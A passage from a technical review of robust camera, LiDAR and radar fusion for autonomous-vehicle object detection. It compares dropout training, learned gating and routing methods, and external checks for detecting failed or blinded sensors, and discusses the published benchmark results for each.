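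In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, Paek and Kong (2025) apply the same principle to a camera, LiDAR and 4D radar, which also measures height. Their system, ASF, divides each sensor's BEV map into small patches and projects them into a common feature space, where an attention step combines the sensors' features at each position. They trained the three sensor networks separately and froze them, then trained the fusion on all seven combinations of sensors. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations for n sensors. Treating six cameras and a LiDAR as separate inputs would give 127, so randomly dropping sensors during training would be more practical.

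Paek and Kong tested ASF on K-Radar, a dataset with a lot of bad weather, and counted a predicted box as correct if it overlapped the real one by at least 30%. These scores are not comparable with those on nuScenes. For cars, ASF scored 79.3 with all three sensors, 77.3 without the camera and 52.7 without LiDAR. With only one sensor, it scored 47.3 using radar and 14.8 using the single front camera. When LiDAR was missing, radar, which also measures distance, was much more useful than what the network could infer from camera images.

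### Filling the gap from earlier frames

ModalPatch, by Li and colleagues, is an add-on for an existing detector, whose own weights stay frozen. It stores each sensor's feature maps from the last six frames. If a sensor drops out, an attention network predicts how its features have changed since the previous frame and adds the change:

x̂(t) = x(t − 1) + Δ(t)

Training needs no faulty data, because the predicted features can be compared with the real features of frame t. A second network then refines each sensor's predicted features using the other's, giving less weight to positions where the estimated error is large. ModalPatch can produce detections even when both sensors are missing, which a network that processes each frame separately cannot learn from dropout.

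With each sensor absent from a random half of the frames, ModalPatch raised BEVFusion's mAP from 27.7 to 31.4, UniBEV's from 35.5 to 46.3 and MEFormer's from 27.9 to 44.1. MEFormer's starting score is oddly low for a detector that works with either sensor. All four combinations of working and missing sensors are equally common in this test, so averaging MEFormer's published scores, as done earlier for BEVFusion, gives a rough estimate of (71.5 + 63.6 + 42.5 + 0) / 4, or about 44. The same method gives 39 for UniBEV, only 4 points above its starting score.

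The likely cause is that Li and colleagues replaced MEFormer's missing data with zeros, whereas MEFormer was trained with the missing tokens left out. For UniBEV, they used the model's built-in method for handling a missing input. If this explanation is right, much of ModalPatch's 16-point gain on MEFormer only corrects a mismatch between training and testing in how a missing sensor is represented. An engineer could introduce the same mismatch in a real car, which would largely waste the dropout training.

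Predictions from earlier frames also get worse as a fault persists. During a fault, ModalPatch stores its own predictions in the memory, and later predictions build on them. After six missing frames in a row, the memory holds no real measurement from that sensor. The published tests rarely reach this point. At a random loss rate of 50%, a gap lasts two frames on average, and the chance that six given frames are all missing is 1.6%.

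If the frames are the labelled ones in nuScenes, which are half a second apart, six of them cover three seconds. A car at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time, so much of the nearby scene is new. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van after the LiDAR has failed, no stored LiDAR frame shows them there, and only the cameras can detect them. Stored frames are a good way to bridge a brief LiDAR loss, but the system should stop using them after a set time.

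The best published score without LiDAR comes from *MambaFusion*, in which Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on eight-frame clips with a dropout rate of 15%. The detector scored 74.9 on complete data, about 50 (67.3% of that) without LiDAR, and about 64 (85.2%) without cameras. Unlike most of the other detectors, it also merges detections from mirrored copies of the input. Narayanan and colleagues don't specify whether the earlier frames in a clip lost their LiDAR data too. If they didn't, the score without LiDAR describes only the first moments after a failure.

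### How much the training recovers

Zhang and colleagues retrained the main robust detectors and tested them under the same conditions on nuScenes. The table gives their mAP, along with that of the unprotected BEVFusion-MIT for comparison. MoME is another detector with a learned router.

| Detector | Complete data | No cameras | 120° LiDAR view | No LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT, unprotected | 66.9 | 56.2 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
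| BEVFusion-MIT, dropout only | 56.1 | 44.1 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 57.1 | 38.9 | 33.5 |
| Grace-BEV (BEVFusion-MIT) | 68.3 | 63.6 | 41.1 | 32.8 |
| Grace-BEV (GraphBEV) | 69.3 | 64.2 | 42.8 | 34.2 |
| Grace-BEV (BEVFusion-AD) | 69.2 | 65.7 | 42.1 | 34.7 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 61.0 | 41.7 | 37.8 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 61.4 | 48.6 | 40.6 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 62.1 | 49.9 | 41.0 |

When the LiDAR covers only a third of the circle around the vehicle, the detectors trained to work without one sensor also score about twice as high as the detector without this training, except for BEVFusion-MIT with dropout only. Learning to work without LiDAR evidently helps in the parts of the scene that the LiDAR no longer covers.

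The last column partly reflects how good each detector's image network is, so it is fairer to compare each detector with a camera-only version from its own study. Without LiDAR, Grace-BEV scores 32.8, compared with 32.6 for its camera path after Phase 1. UniBEV scores 35.0, compared with 36.9 for its camera-only version, and CMT scores 38.3, compared with 40.6. Only MEFormer clearly improves, scoring 42.5, which is 1.9 points above the camera-only CMT. Training with LiDAR may have helped its shared decoder learn about geometry, but its three passes over every sample may also explain the gain.

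All four methods score within about two points of camera-only detection. That is a large improvement on 0.0, but it means they preserve a camera detector inside the fusion network and add little to it. A better camera detector, such as StreamPETR, which scores 55.0, would probably raise the score these methods can reach.

Some of the accuracy lost without LiDAR is harder to recover. Cha and colleagues broke down the scores of PETR, a camera-only detector, by distance. It scored 53.1 for objects within 20 metres, 31.8 between 20 and 30 metres, and 14.5 beyond 30 metres. CMT, using both cameras and LiDAR, scored 81.0, 65.8 and 42.5 over the same ranges. In night scenes, PETR scored 17.2 and CMT 42.8. Night scenes are harder for both detectors, but a car that loses its LiDAR at night has to rely on cameras when they work least well.

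Training for the loss of one sensor also helps little when the data from both are degraded. In the heaviest simulated snow, CMT scored 1.9 and the three Grace-BEV detectors scored between 2.4 and 2.6. Training on snow might raise these scores somewhat, but a network cannot reliably detect an object that leaves no trace in either the images or the point cloud.

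## Learned weighting of sensors by reliability

Modality dropout trains a network to work when a sensor delivers no data. A sensor in fog or behind a dirty window still delivers some good data, so a network that can only use or ignore the whole sensor must either accept bad measurements or discard good ones. Many detectors therefore use a learned gate, which computes each sensor's weight from the current input.

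### Weights computed from the input

In its simplest form, gated fusion is a weighted sum:

y = w_C(x) x_C + w_L(x) x_L

Here x_C and x_L are the camera and LiDAR features, and a small network computes the weights w_C and w_L from the input x. UniBEV's average has the same form, but its weights stay fixed after training unless a sensor is missing. Some gates use softmax, so the weights add up to 1. Others use the sigmoid function, sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), which sets each weight independently to a value between 0 and 1.

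Engineers need a gate because they don't know how large each sensor's errors are at every moment. With known errors, the best weights for two independent distance estimates are proportional to 1/s², where s is the typical error of each estimate. Suppose the camera estimate is 33 metres with a typical error of 3 metres, and the LiDAR measurement is 30 metres with a typical error of 0.3 metres. The LiDAR then gets 99% of the weight, and the result is 30.03 metres. But if a mirror causes a false LiDAR return at 50 metres, the same weights give 49.8 metres. A useful gate would detect signs of the false return in the data and lower the LiDAR's weight.

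Gates of this kind appeared in camera-LiDAR networks by 2018. *Robust Deep Multi-modal Learning Based on Gated Information Fusion Network* (2018) multiplies the camera and LiDAR feature maps by separate weight maps, so a sensor can count more in one part of the scene than in another. NetGated, another early design, computes just one weight per sensor, as *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019) explains. *3D-CVF* (2020) computes its camera gate from both sensors' features:

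g_C = sigmoid(Conv([x_C, x_L]))

The brackets stand for concatenation. The network multiplies the camera features by g_C and the LiDAR features by a second gate with its own convolution. If the convolution for g_C gives 1.4 at some position, the gate is 0.8 and a camera feature of 2 becomes 1.6. If it gives −1.4, the gate is 0.2 and the feature becomes 0.4. *LiRaFusion* (2024) later applied gates to LiDAR and radar, and *ContextualFusion* (2024) computed gates from the driving context.

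A gate alone can't do much about missing LiDAR. If the missing features are zeros, they stay zero whatever their weight, so the gate can only help by raising the weights of the camera features. In the earlier example of a BEV cell containing a car, the cameras contributed 0.7 to a sum with an offset of −3. Raising a sigmoid gate from 0.5 to 1 would at most double that contribution to 1.4, still far too little to overcome the offset. The later layers also have to learn to work without LiDAR, so gated detectors usually need dropout or injected damage in training.

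Recent designs differ mainly in whether they weight a whole frame, a single object query or a single cell of the BEV grid. Weighting smaller units lets the network discard a damaged region and keep the rest, but each weight then depends on less data.

### One weight for the whole frame

In Grace-BEV, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, a small network called TrustGate mixes the LiDAR-guided camera map (A) with the independent one (B) in three steps:

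s = [average of each LiDAR channel, maximum of each LiDAR channel]

α = sigmoid(W₂ ReLU(W₁ s))

F = α F_A + (1 − α) F_B

The first step summarises the whole LiDAR feature map in two numbers per channel. The second turns these numbers into a single coefficient α, and the third uses α to mix two maps of image features, A and B. If a feature is 2 in map A and 1 in map B, an α of 0.81 gives 1.81 and an α of 0.49 gives 1.49. TrustGate therefore weighs two ways of placing image features, rather than the cameras against the LiDAR. The LiDAR map enters the network separately, at the next stage.

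When LiDAR is absent, mixing with the learned coefficient α scores only 1.2 points higher than map B alone. With four LiDAR beams left, the gain is 14.3 points (46.9 against 32.6). In the same tests, the learned coefficient outscored three hand-written formulas for α.

A single coefficient handles local damage poorly. If the LiDAR covers only a third of the circle around the car, map A may be better in that third and map B elsewhere, but α is the same in both regions. Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation. Averages and maxima also contain no positions, so a LiDAR that has turned by two degrees produces almost the same statistics as a correctly mounted one. A frozen LiDAR that repeats a good frame produces exactly that frame's statistics. TrustGate can hardly respond to either fault, although misalignment was among the most harmful LiDAR faults in the Apollo tests.

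Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, also compute weights for a whole frame, but one for each sensor. Their detector, ReliFusion, learns to convert camera and LiDAR features into vectors that lie close together for undamaged pairs and farther apart when the data is corrupted. From the LiDAR's vector z_L it computes a confidence

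C_L = sigmoid(W_L z_L + b_L)

and it does the same for the cameras. Attention then runs in both directions. Camera features act as queries that collect LiDAR features, and LiDAR features act as queries that collect camera features. ReliFusion multiplies the collected LiDAR features by C_L and the collected camera features by C_C, then adds the two results.

The confidence scores raised the mAP from 40.3 to 44.9 with a 120-degree LiDAR view, and from 20.4 to 24.6 without LiDAR. Most of the improvement without LiDAR came from other components. The simplest version scored 5.1, and adding attention across views and earlier frames had already raised that to 17.2. The final mAP may be modest because the network applies the confidence scores only to features it has already collected. Even if C_L is zero, the empty LiDAR map still supplies the queries that determine which camera features the network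 collects.

### A decoder for each object query

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, choose between sensors for each possible object. Their detector, MoME, builds on CMT and has three decoders, which use camera features, LiDAR features or both. A router handles each object query as follows:

1. It projects the query's 3D position into the LiDAR map and into a camera image.
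2. It attends only to the features nearby, in a window of 5 by 5 LiDAR cells and one of 15 by 15 image cells. The LiDAR window covers 3 by 3 metres.
3. It computes three probabilities, one per decoder, that add up to 1.
4. It sends the query to the decoder with the highest probability.

If the probabilities are 0.05 for LiDAR, 0.55 for the cameras and 0.40 for both, only the camera decoder processes the query. The LiDAR features then don't affect how that object is decoded, whereas with a soft weight of 0.1 or 0.2 they still could.

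Park and colleagues first train the three decoders on complete data. Then they freeze them and train the router for two epochs, removing the LiDAR input from a third of the samples and the camera input from another third. The label for every query in a frame is the camera decoder if the LiDAR is missing, the LiDAR decoder if the cameras are missing, and the joint decoder otherwise. The loss is the cross-entropy between these labels and the router's probabilities.

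MoME scored 42.5 without LiDAR and 50.6 with a 120-degree LiDAR view, compared with 38.3 and 43.9 for CMT. With a router that attended to the whole scene instead of small windows, MoME scored only 25.7 on the partial view, though it did just as well when all the LiDAR data was gone. Running all three decoders and keeping the prediction with the highest confidence lowered the score on complete data to 33.4, because the decoders' confidence scores are on different scales.

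The following table shows where the router sent the queries under different conditions.

| Condition | Joint decoder | LiDAR decoder | Camera decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| No LiDAR | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| No cameras | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 120° LiDAR view | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Half of objects without returns | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Mud on the camera lenses | 81% | 15% | 4% |
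| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Snow | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Strong sunlight | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Night | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The router responds well to missing data. When the LiDAR's view is limited to 120 degrees, or 33% of the circle, the router sends 38% of the queries to the joint decoder. But in fog, snow, sunlight and darkness, it routes queries almost as it does with complete data. Even at night, when the images are poor, it sends no queries to the LiDAR decoder.

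The training labels probably explain this. The router learns from them to recognise an absent sensor, but in fog both sensors are present, and no label indicates which decoder would have detected the object best. MoME does beat CMT by 0.9 to 1.6 points in simulated fog, snow and sunlight, but it also leads by 0.9 points on complete data, so most of that advantage probably doesn't come from the routing.

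Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, give the router information about the scene as a whole. Their detector has the same three kinds of decoder. It summarises all camera and LiDAR features in one vector c, and in training it matches this vector to a text that describes the scene's conditions, such as the weather and time of day. On the road it needs no text. The router combines c with the local evidence e around a query:

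(p_C, p_L, p_CL) = softmax(MLP([e, c]))

where MLP is a small network. Zhao and colleagues report that in bad weather SARFusion uses the single-sensor decoders more often but keeps a considerable share of the queries in the joint one.

SARFusion scored 69.2 in simulated fog, 7.8 points above CMT (61.4), the best competitor in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. However, Park and colleagues report 66.3 for CMT in fog and 67.9 for MoME, which Zhao and colleagues left out. Against those figures, SARFusion's lead shrinks to 2.9 and 1.3 points. It's also unclear how much the scene vector contributes in bad weather, because the published ablations use complete data. On complete data, the vector raised the score from 70.8 to 71.1. Without the text descriptions in training, the score was 69.6, lower than with no scene vector.

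### Weights for individual cells

After TrustGate has mixed the camera maps, Grace-BEV applies a second gate. It concatenates the LiDAR map and the mixed camera map into one map M, then computes

G = sigmoid(Conv₂(Conv₁(M)))

y = Conv₃(M ⊙ G)

where ⊙ multiplies matching elements. Every feature in every cell therefore gets its own weight, based on an area of at least 5 by 5 cells. Training starts with all weights close to 0.5, so neither sensor has an advantage.

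Zhang and colleagues trained versions with and without each gate, all with dropout:

| Version | Complete data | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gate | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Element-wise gate only | 67.5 | 15.5 | 57.8 |
| TrustGate only | 67.2 | 28.5 | 56.0 |
| Both | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

The element-wise gate alone barely helps when LiDAR is missing, as expected if it can only rescale camera features that already depend on LiDAR. TrustGate helps more because it comes with the independent camera map. The combination raises the processing time per frame only from 40.76 to 40.81 milliseconds.

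A weight can also depend on where a cell is. Palladin, Dietze and colleagues (2025), in *SAMFusion*, combine LiDAR and radar this way because LiDAR is more precise close to the car and radar holds up better far away:

y = MLP(f(d) x_L + (1 − f(d)) x_R)

Here d is the cell's distance from the car, x_R are the radar features, and f is a bell curve that falls with distance. In its standard form,

f(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

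The network learns only the width σ. If σ were 40 metres, the LiDAR would have a weight of 0.88 at 20 metres, 0.61 at 40 and 0.14 at 80.

This weighting raised the average precision for pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away from 29.5 to 35.6 by day and from 24.0 to 26.9 at night. But σ doesn't change after training, so the LiDAR gets the same weight at 60 metres in clear air and in dense fog. SAMFusion handles poor visibility mainly through attention between the sensors and through an extra one, a gated camera. This camera lights the scene with infrared flashes and times its exposure so that light scattered back by nearby fog doesn't reach the image. (The name has nothing to do with learned gates.)

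Palladin and colleagues tested SAMFusion in real fog and snow, which is rare in this field. They used SeeingThroughFog, a dataset of about 13,000 labelled frames from northern Europe. In fog, SAMFusion scored 34.3 for distant pedestrians, while the best detector using only a camera and LiDAR scored 17.1. For distant cars, the scores were nearly equal, at 53.0 and 52.3. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because SAMFusion also used two more kinds of sensor.

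### Learning unreliability from injected damage

The gates above learn their weights mostly from detection errors or from missing sensors. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to estimate how damaged each part of its input is. The system, VG-SAF, drives a simulated car using a front camera and a LiDAR, and outputs the car's next four positions rather than object boxes.

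Software damages the training data in 13 ways. Eight, such as mud, glare and motion blur, affect the camera, and five, such as a blocked sector or dust, affect the LiDAR. For each damaged frame, the software stores a mask M, which is 0 where a pixel is untouched, 1 where it is destroyed, and a value in between where the damage is partial. The mask therefore labels the location and severity of the damage without manual work.

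Each sensor has its own perception network, which outputs an unreliability value V for every pixel alongside its normal predictions. During training, the network processes a clean and a damaged copy of the same frame. The target for the damaged copy is

V_target = V_clean × e^(kM)

For three of the four outputs, k is 3, so V should be 20 times higher at a destroyed pixel than at a clean one, and 4.5 times higher at a half-damaged one. For the LiDAR's object detector, k is 4.6, so V should be 100 times higher at a destroyed pixel than at a clean one. Tao and colleagues then freeze both networks and train the fusion stage, which computes two kinds of weight from V.

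**The local gate** applies to each cell of a sensor's feature map:

A = exp(−ηV)

V is now the highest unreliability within the cell, and η is a learned gain. With η = 0.2, a cell with V = 2 gets a weight of 0.67, and one with V = 10 gets 0.14. LiDAR cells at this stage are 4 metres wide, so a small damaged spot lowers the weight of a fairly large area.

**The trust weight** applies to a whole sensor:

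(t_C, t_L) = softmax(−λ_C q_C, −λ_L q_L)

λ_C and λ_L are two more learned gains, and q is the lower quartile of the sensor's V values across its cells. If a small part of the view is damaged, q hardly changes and the local gate alone handles the damage, but q rises if nearly all of the view is damaged. With both gains at 0.1, q_C = 1 and q_L = 21, the LiDAR's trust is 0.12 and the camera's is 0.88.

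VG-SAF then applies a floor of 0.15:

t′ = 0.15 + 0.7t

The floor keeps both trust weights between 0.15 and 0.85, and raises the LiDAR's weight in the example from 0.12 to 0.23. Tao and colleagues added it because a badly degraded sensor may still capture something useful, such as a lane edge or a traffic light. The car can still disregard bad data, because a cell's final weight is t′ × A, and A can approach zero. When 90% of the LiDAR data was damaged, the LiDAR's average final weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01.

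The network learns an unrestricted number γ and computes each gain as ln(1 + e^γ) + 0.0001, which keeps the gains positive. A higher estimated unreliability V can therefore only lower a sensor's own weight. Without this constraint, a chance pattern in the training data could lead to a negative gain, which would give damaged regions more weight. The guarantee still depends on the estimate, because the weight doesn't fall if V doesn't rise when a sensor is damaged.

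### How VG-SAF responds to individual faults

Tao and colleagues measured how much V rose and how much trust in the damaged sensor fell under each fault at high severity. The table shows ten of the 13 faults.

| Fault | Average damage | V compared with clean data | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: black, white or snowy image | 100% | 37.5× | −0.11 |
| Camera: motion blur | 91% | 29.1× | −0.07 |
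| Camera: mud on the lens | 59% | 11.8× | −0.02 |
| Camera: low light | 60% | 7.1× | −0.01 |
| Camera: colour shift | 11% | 1.1× | 0.00 |
| LiDAR: jammed | 100% | 57.9× | −0.47 |
| LiDAR: blocked sector | 64% | 37.7× | −0.33 |
| LiDAR: lost returns, more at some distances | 52% | 6.2× | −0.10 |
| LiDAR: noise in the features | 54% | 5.7× | −0.16 |
| LiDAR: dust | 18% | 3.2× | −0.02 |

Twelve of the 13 faults at least tripled V. The exception was the colour shift, which imitates a badly calibrated camera. Tao and colleagues suggest that the image network is insensitive to such changes, but the labels may also have contributed. The colour shift had an average damage value of 11%, so under the training formula the target factor was only e^(3 × 0.11), or 1.4. The software had effectively marked the colour shift as harmless. Nobody has tested whether it is, and it could matter for reading traffic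 lights.

None of the five LiDAR faults in these tests is an empty point cloud, since even the jammed LiDAR produces false returns. VG-SAF's results therefore don't show how it would perform with an empty point cloud, the condition in which BEVFusion scores 0.0. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the local gate can't find reliable areas once a signal is completely lost, and they recommend adding a sensor-health signal or a fallback.

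### Driving with damaged sensors

The driving tests used Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres in length. The chosen fault affected every frame of each route. The results use the older CARLA driving score.

| System | Camera damaged | LiDAR damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
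| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

TransFuser combines the sensors by attention but does not estimate their quality. With a damaged LiDAR, VG-SAF completed slightly more of each route than TransFuser (92.5% against 88.7%) and had a better infraction score (0.53 against 0.44, where 1 means no infractions).

VG-SAF leads in all three conditions, but the individual differences are uncertain. Each score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points, so the lead of 8.5 points with a damaged LiDAR is less than twice its standard error. The lead of 13.7 points with both sensors damaged is more convincing.

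Part of VG-SAF's lead may also come from training. It was trained on the same types of fault used in the test, though on other routes and partly at lower severities. Tao and colleagues gave all systems the same training data but don't specify whether it included the injected faults. If TransFuser was trained only on clean data, the comparison measures the combined benefit of the gates and of training on faulty samples.

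The table also lacks the most useful baseline for a damaged LiDAR, a system that drives with the camera alone. Without it, readers can't check whether the fusion system meets the minimum standard that Yu and colleagues proposed, which is to do no worse than a system built for the remaining sensor.

In a separate test, Tao and colleagues switched off parts of the weighting in the trained network. With about half of both sensors' data damaged, the typical error of the predicted positions was 1.3 metres without weights, 0.4 metres with the trust weights and 0.3 metres with both kinds of weights. Because the network was trained with its weights on, switching them off probably makes them look more important than comparing separately trained networks would.

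### What a gate value does not mean

Training usually provides no basis for interpreting a gate value of 0.8 as 80% sensor reliability. The network multiplies the gate by a feature, and only the product affects the result. If training doubles all of one sensor's features and halves its gate, the detections don't change. For example, a gate of 0.8 and a feature of 2 give 1.6, as do a gate of 0.4 and a feature of 4.

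VG-SAF's weights come closer to measuring reliability because they depend on labelled damage, but they still aren't comparable between sensors. On clean data, the camera's average weight is 0.50 and the LiDAR's is 0.25, although both sensors work perfectly. When 90% of the camera data is damaged, the camera's weight falls only to 0.38 and the LiDAR's rises to 0.34, so the camera still has the larger weight. When both sensors are damaged equally, the camera's weight increases. Tao and colleagues explain that V varies over a much wider range for the LiDAR than for the camera. A completely useless camera image lowers the camera's trust weight by 0.11, while moderate noise lowers the LiDAR's by 0.16.

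When neither sensor is damaged, a term in the training loss pulls both trust weights towards 0.5, so equal weights on clean data don't measure the sensors' relative reliability.

*Optimized Gated Deep Learning Architectures for Sensor Fusion* (2018) examined NetGated and found that its fusion weights didn't always rank features by importance. The paper calls this the inconsistency of fusion weights and warns that corrupted features can receive misleadingly large weights.

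A gate that responds to the input may do no better than fixed weights. *Reliability-Gated Fusion of Consumer Head and Foot IMUs for Lower-Body 3D Pose* (2026) estimates the position of a person's legs from motion sensors on the head and feet. Most of the learned gates with one weight per sensor did no better than fixed weights under any fault. Gates with separate weights for different groups of channels reduced the error on clean data by 11.9 millimetres compared with fixed weights. Body-worn sensors are very different from driving sensors, but the comparison with fixed weights is useful, and the driving studies rarely include it.

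*Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) proves that, for estimates with normally distributed errors, lowering a sensor's weight can never make the combined estimate more certain. In the earlier distance example, counting the LiDAR's information at a hundredth of its value gives both sensors equal weight and raises the typical error of the combined estimate from 0.3 to 2.1 metres. The estimate therefore becomes suitably less certain once the weight has fallen, but the proofs don't show that the weight will fall when the sensor is damaged, and the paper states that they don't assume it will.

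TrustGate is the clearest example in a driving detector of a learned weight that does not measure reliability. Its average mixing coefficient, α, falls from 0.81 on complete data to about 0.49 when there is no LiDAR. Interpreting α as the LiDAR's reliability would therefore mean that an absent sensor is 49% reliable. Zhang and colleagues say that α is a mixing coefficient trained to improve detection, not a calibrated estimate of reliability.

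The value of 0.49 may be a default of the formula rather than learned. The published formula for α has no offset, so an all-zero LiDAR map would give α = sigmoid(0) = 0.5 regardless of the weights. The actual map probably isn't exactly zero, and the code may include an offset, but the measured value is close to this default.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with this. TrustGate's only input is the LiDAR map, so without LiDAR α should be about 0.49 in every frame. Yet when they fixed α at 0.5, the detector scored 24.1 without LiDAR, compared with 32.8 when α was learned. A change of 0.01 in α shouldn't lower the score by almost 9 points, and they don't explain the difference.

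The coefficient α would also be a poor fault detector. It generally falls as damage gets worse, but Zhang and colleagues found that its values for clean, mildly damaged and severely damaged frames overlap substantially. Any threshold on α would therefore miss some damaged frames or flag some clean ones.

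## Detecting a failed or blinded sensor

When the fusion network Grace-BEV loses all six cameras, its accuracy falls only slightly, and it still outputs an ordinary list of boxes. Nothing in that list shows that the car now depends on LiDAR alone, or that one more fault would leave it blind. Possenti and colleagues make the general point that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so a car needs separate fault detection.

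Box confidence scores don't fill this gap, because a missed object has no box and therefore no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether a low maximum score in a frame indicates that the LiDAR detector CenterPoint has missed a road user ahead. This indicator did worse than guessing, probably because crowded frames contain more missed objects but also more objects that are easy to detect.

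Engineers therefore add checks outside the network. These start inside the sensor and end with the car's own estimate of its surroundings.

### The sensor's self-diagnosis

LiDAR manufacturers build in self-tests partly for eye safety, since a stuck scanner could keep the laser pointed at one spot. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang et al., 2024) describes the typical design, based on manufacturers' patents. At power-on, the sensor enters an initialization state, in which it tests itself and brings its motor up to speed. It then switches to normal operation and repeats the tests periodically. A minor fault puts it into a warning state, and it keeps running with reduced performance. After a severe fault, it enters a power-off state and typically cuts its power or communication.

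Jin and colleagues also reproduce the fault list of an unnamed manufacturer. These are some of its entries:

| Fault | Condition | Confirmation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor time synchronisation | More than 5 ms off | One check | Warning, points still valid |
| Blocked window | More than 30% of the area covered | Three checks in a row, 0.1 s apart | Warning, points still valid |
| Overheating | Above 120 °C inside | Five checks in a row, 1 s apart | Warning, point cloud stops |
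| Faulty scanning mirror | Swing more than 20% off | One check | Warning, point cloud stops |
| Faulty receiver | No reference signal or no background noise | One check | Warning, point cloud stops |
| Crashed chip or broken cable | Internal monitoring fails | Under 0.15 s | Sensor powers off |

The receiver test can distinguish a dead receiver from an empty road. A working receiver always picks up some noise, even when no echo returns, so an output with no noise at all indicates a fault.

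The blockage test is much weaker. Mud on 25% of the window triggers no warning, yet on a LiDAR with a 120-degree view it could hide a 30-degree sector, which is 16 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres. Even above the 30% warning limit, the point cloud is listed as valid, so software that checks only validity would keep using it as before.

Self-diagnosis also can't report a fault that stops the sensor from sending messages, so the driving computer has to monitor the connection itself. These tests don't cover faults outside the sensor either. A LiDAR can pass them all after a bump has turned it by two degrees, or while it is measuring a car's reflection in a shop window.

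### Time stamps, counters and repeated frames

The simplest external check is the age of the newest data. If a LiDAR delivers ten frames per second, an age limit of 0.25 seconds triggers an alarm after two missing frames. A car travelling at 20 metres per second will have moved 5 metres since the last frame. The age has to count from the time of measurement, because data that always arrives half a second late would look fresh if the age counted from arrival.

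In *HALO*, Harder, Kulkarni and Behl (2025) use a related check in the safety software of a full-size autonomous racing car. Each monitored program sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and the safety software treats a missing heartbeat as a fault. They also cite earlier work that takes a sudden change in a program's message rate as a sign of trouble.

Packet counters detect smaller gaps, such as the sector missing from a scan after a single lost packet. The counter shows which sector is missing, so the software can distinguish lost data from empty space.

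A frozen sensor that repeats its last good frame can pass both checks if it attaches new time stamps and counter values. Comparing consecutive frames catches this. Measured distances vary slightly from scan to scan, even when the car is standing still, so two identical point clouds almost certainly mean that the sensor has frozen.

None of these checks can detect mud, fog or false returns, because the sensor still sends complete messages on time.

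### Counting returns in each sector

Software can detect a blocked LiDAR window by dividing the view into sectors and comparing the number of returns in each with the expected number. A LiDAR with 32 beams that measures every 0.2 degrees sends 1,600 pulses into a 10-degree sector. Suppose about 1,100 normally return. If mud blocks half the sector, the count drops to about 550, but it can drop just as far when the car drives from a street lined with buildings into open fields.

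Two checks help to distinguish a blocked sensor from a gap in the scene. When the car turns, a gap in the scene moves across the sensor's view, while a gap caused by dirt stays at the same angle. The road close to the car is also a good reference because it is nearly always there and should return light in clear, dry weather. A wet road may not, so the software needs to account for rain before it classifies the sensor as blocked.

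Counting lidar returns by beam as well as by sector reveals a dead laser. Losing one of 32 beams hardly changes a sector's count, but that beam's own count falls to zero.

Sector counts also miss small gaps. If three beams each hit the black car from the earlier example with 17 pulses, the car accounts for 51 of the sector's 1,600 pulses. Losing all 51 changes the count by less than roadside vegetation does. False points can also hide a loss, since returns from fog droplets near the sensor may replace the missing ones from farther away.

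A blinded sensor can appear to improve if a monitor counts only false detections. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) tested LiDARs behind vehicles that threw up water. On one LiDAR without a cleaning system, droplets collected on the window and blocked the view. The detector then reported far fewer false objects because the sensor could no longer measure the spray that had caused them.

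### Agreement between sensors

Cameras and radar can expose LiDAR errors that leave the data stream and the number of returns normal. The usual test squares the difference between two measurements and divides it by the variance expected from their normal errors:

D = (z_C − z_L)² / (s_C² + s_L²)

Here z_C and z_L are the camera and LiDAR distances, and s_C and s_L are their standard deviations. If both sensors work and their errors are independent and normally distributed, D is below 6.6 in 99% of comparisons.

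Suppose the camera estimates 40 metres with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and the LiDAR measures 25 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Then D = 15² / (4² + 0.1²), or about 14, so ordinary measurement error is very unlikely to explain the disagreement. But D would be the same whichever sensor was wrong. The LiDAR may have measured spray in front of a car, the camera may have misjudged the car's distance, or the software may have matched two different objects.

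The test is also fairly insensitive when one sensor is imprecise. With these standard deviations, the distances must differ by more than 10.3 metres to exceed the limit. If a radar with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres replaces the camera, a difference of 1.3 metres is enough.

A 99% limit applied to every object produces many false alarms. With 20 objects in view and ten frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means two false alarms per second. A whole-sensor alarm therefore needs a stricter limit, or the software has to combine many comparisons.

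Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which establishes what. They apply a result from the diagnosis of computers with several processors. If each test compares two components, and N components can fail, the tests can identify at most

(N − 1) / 2

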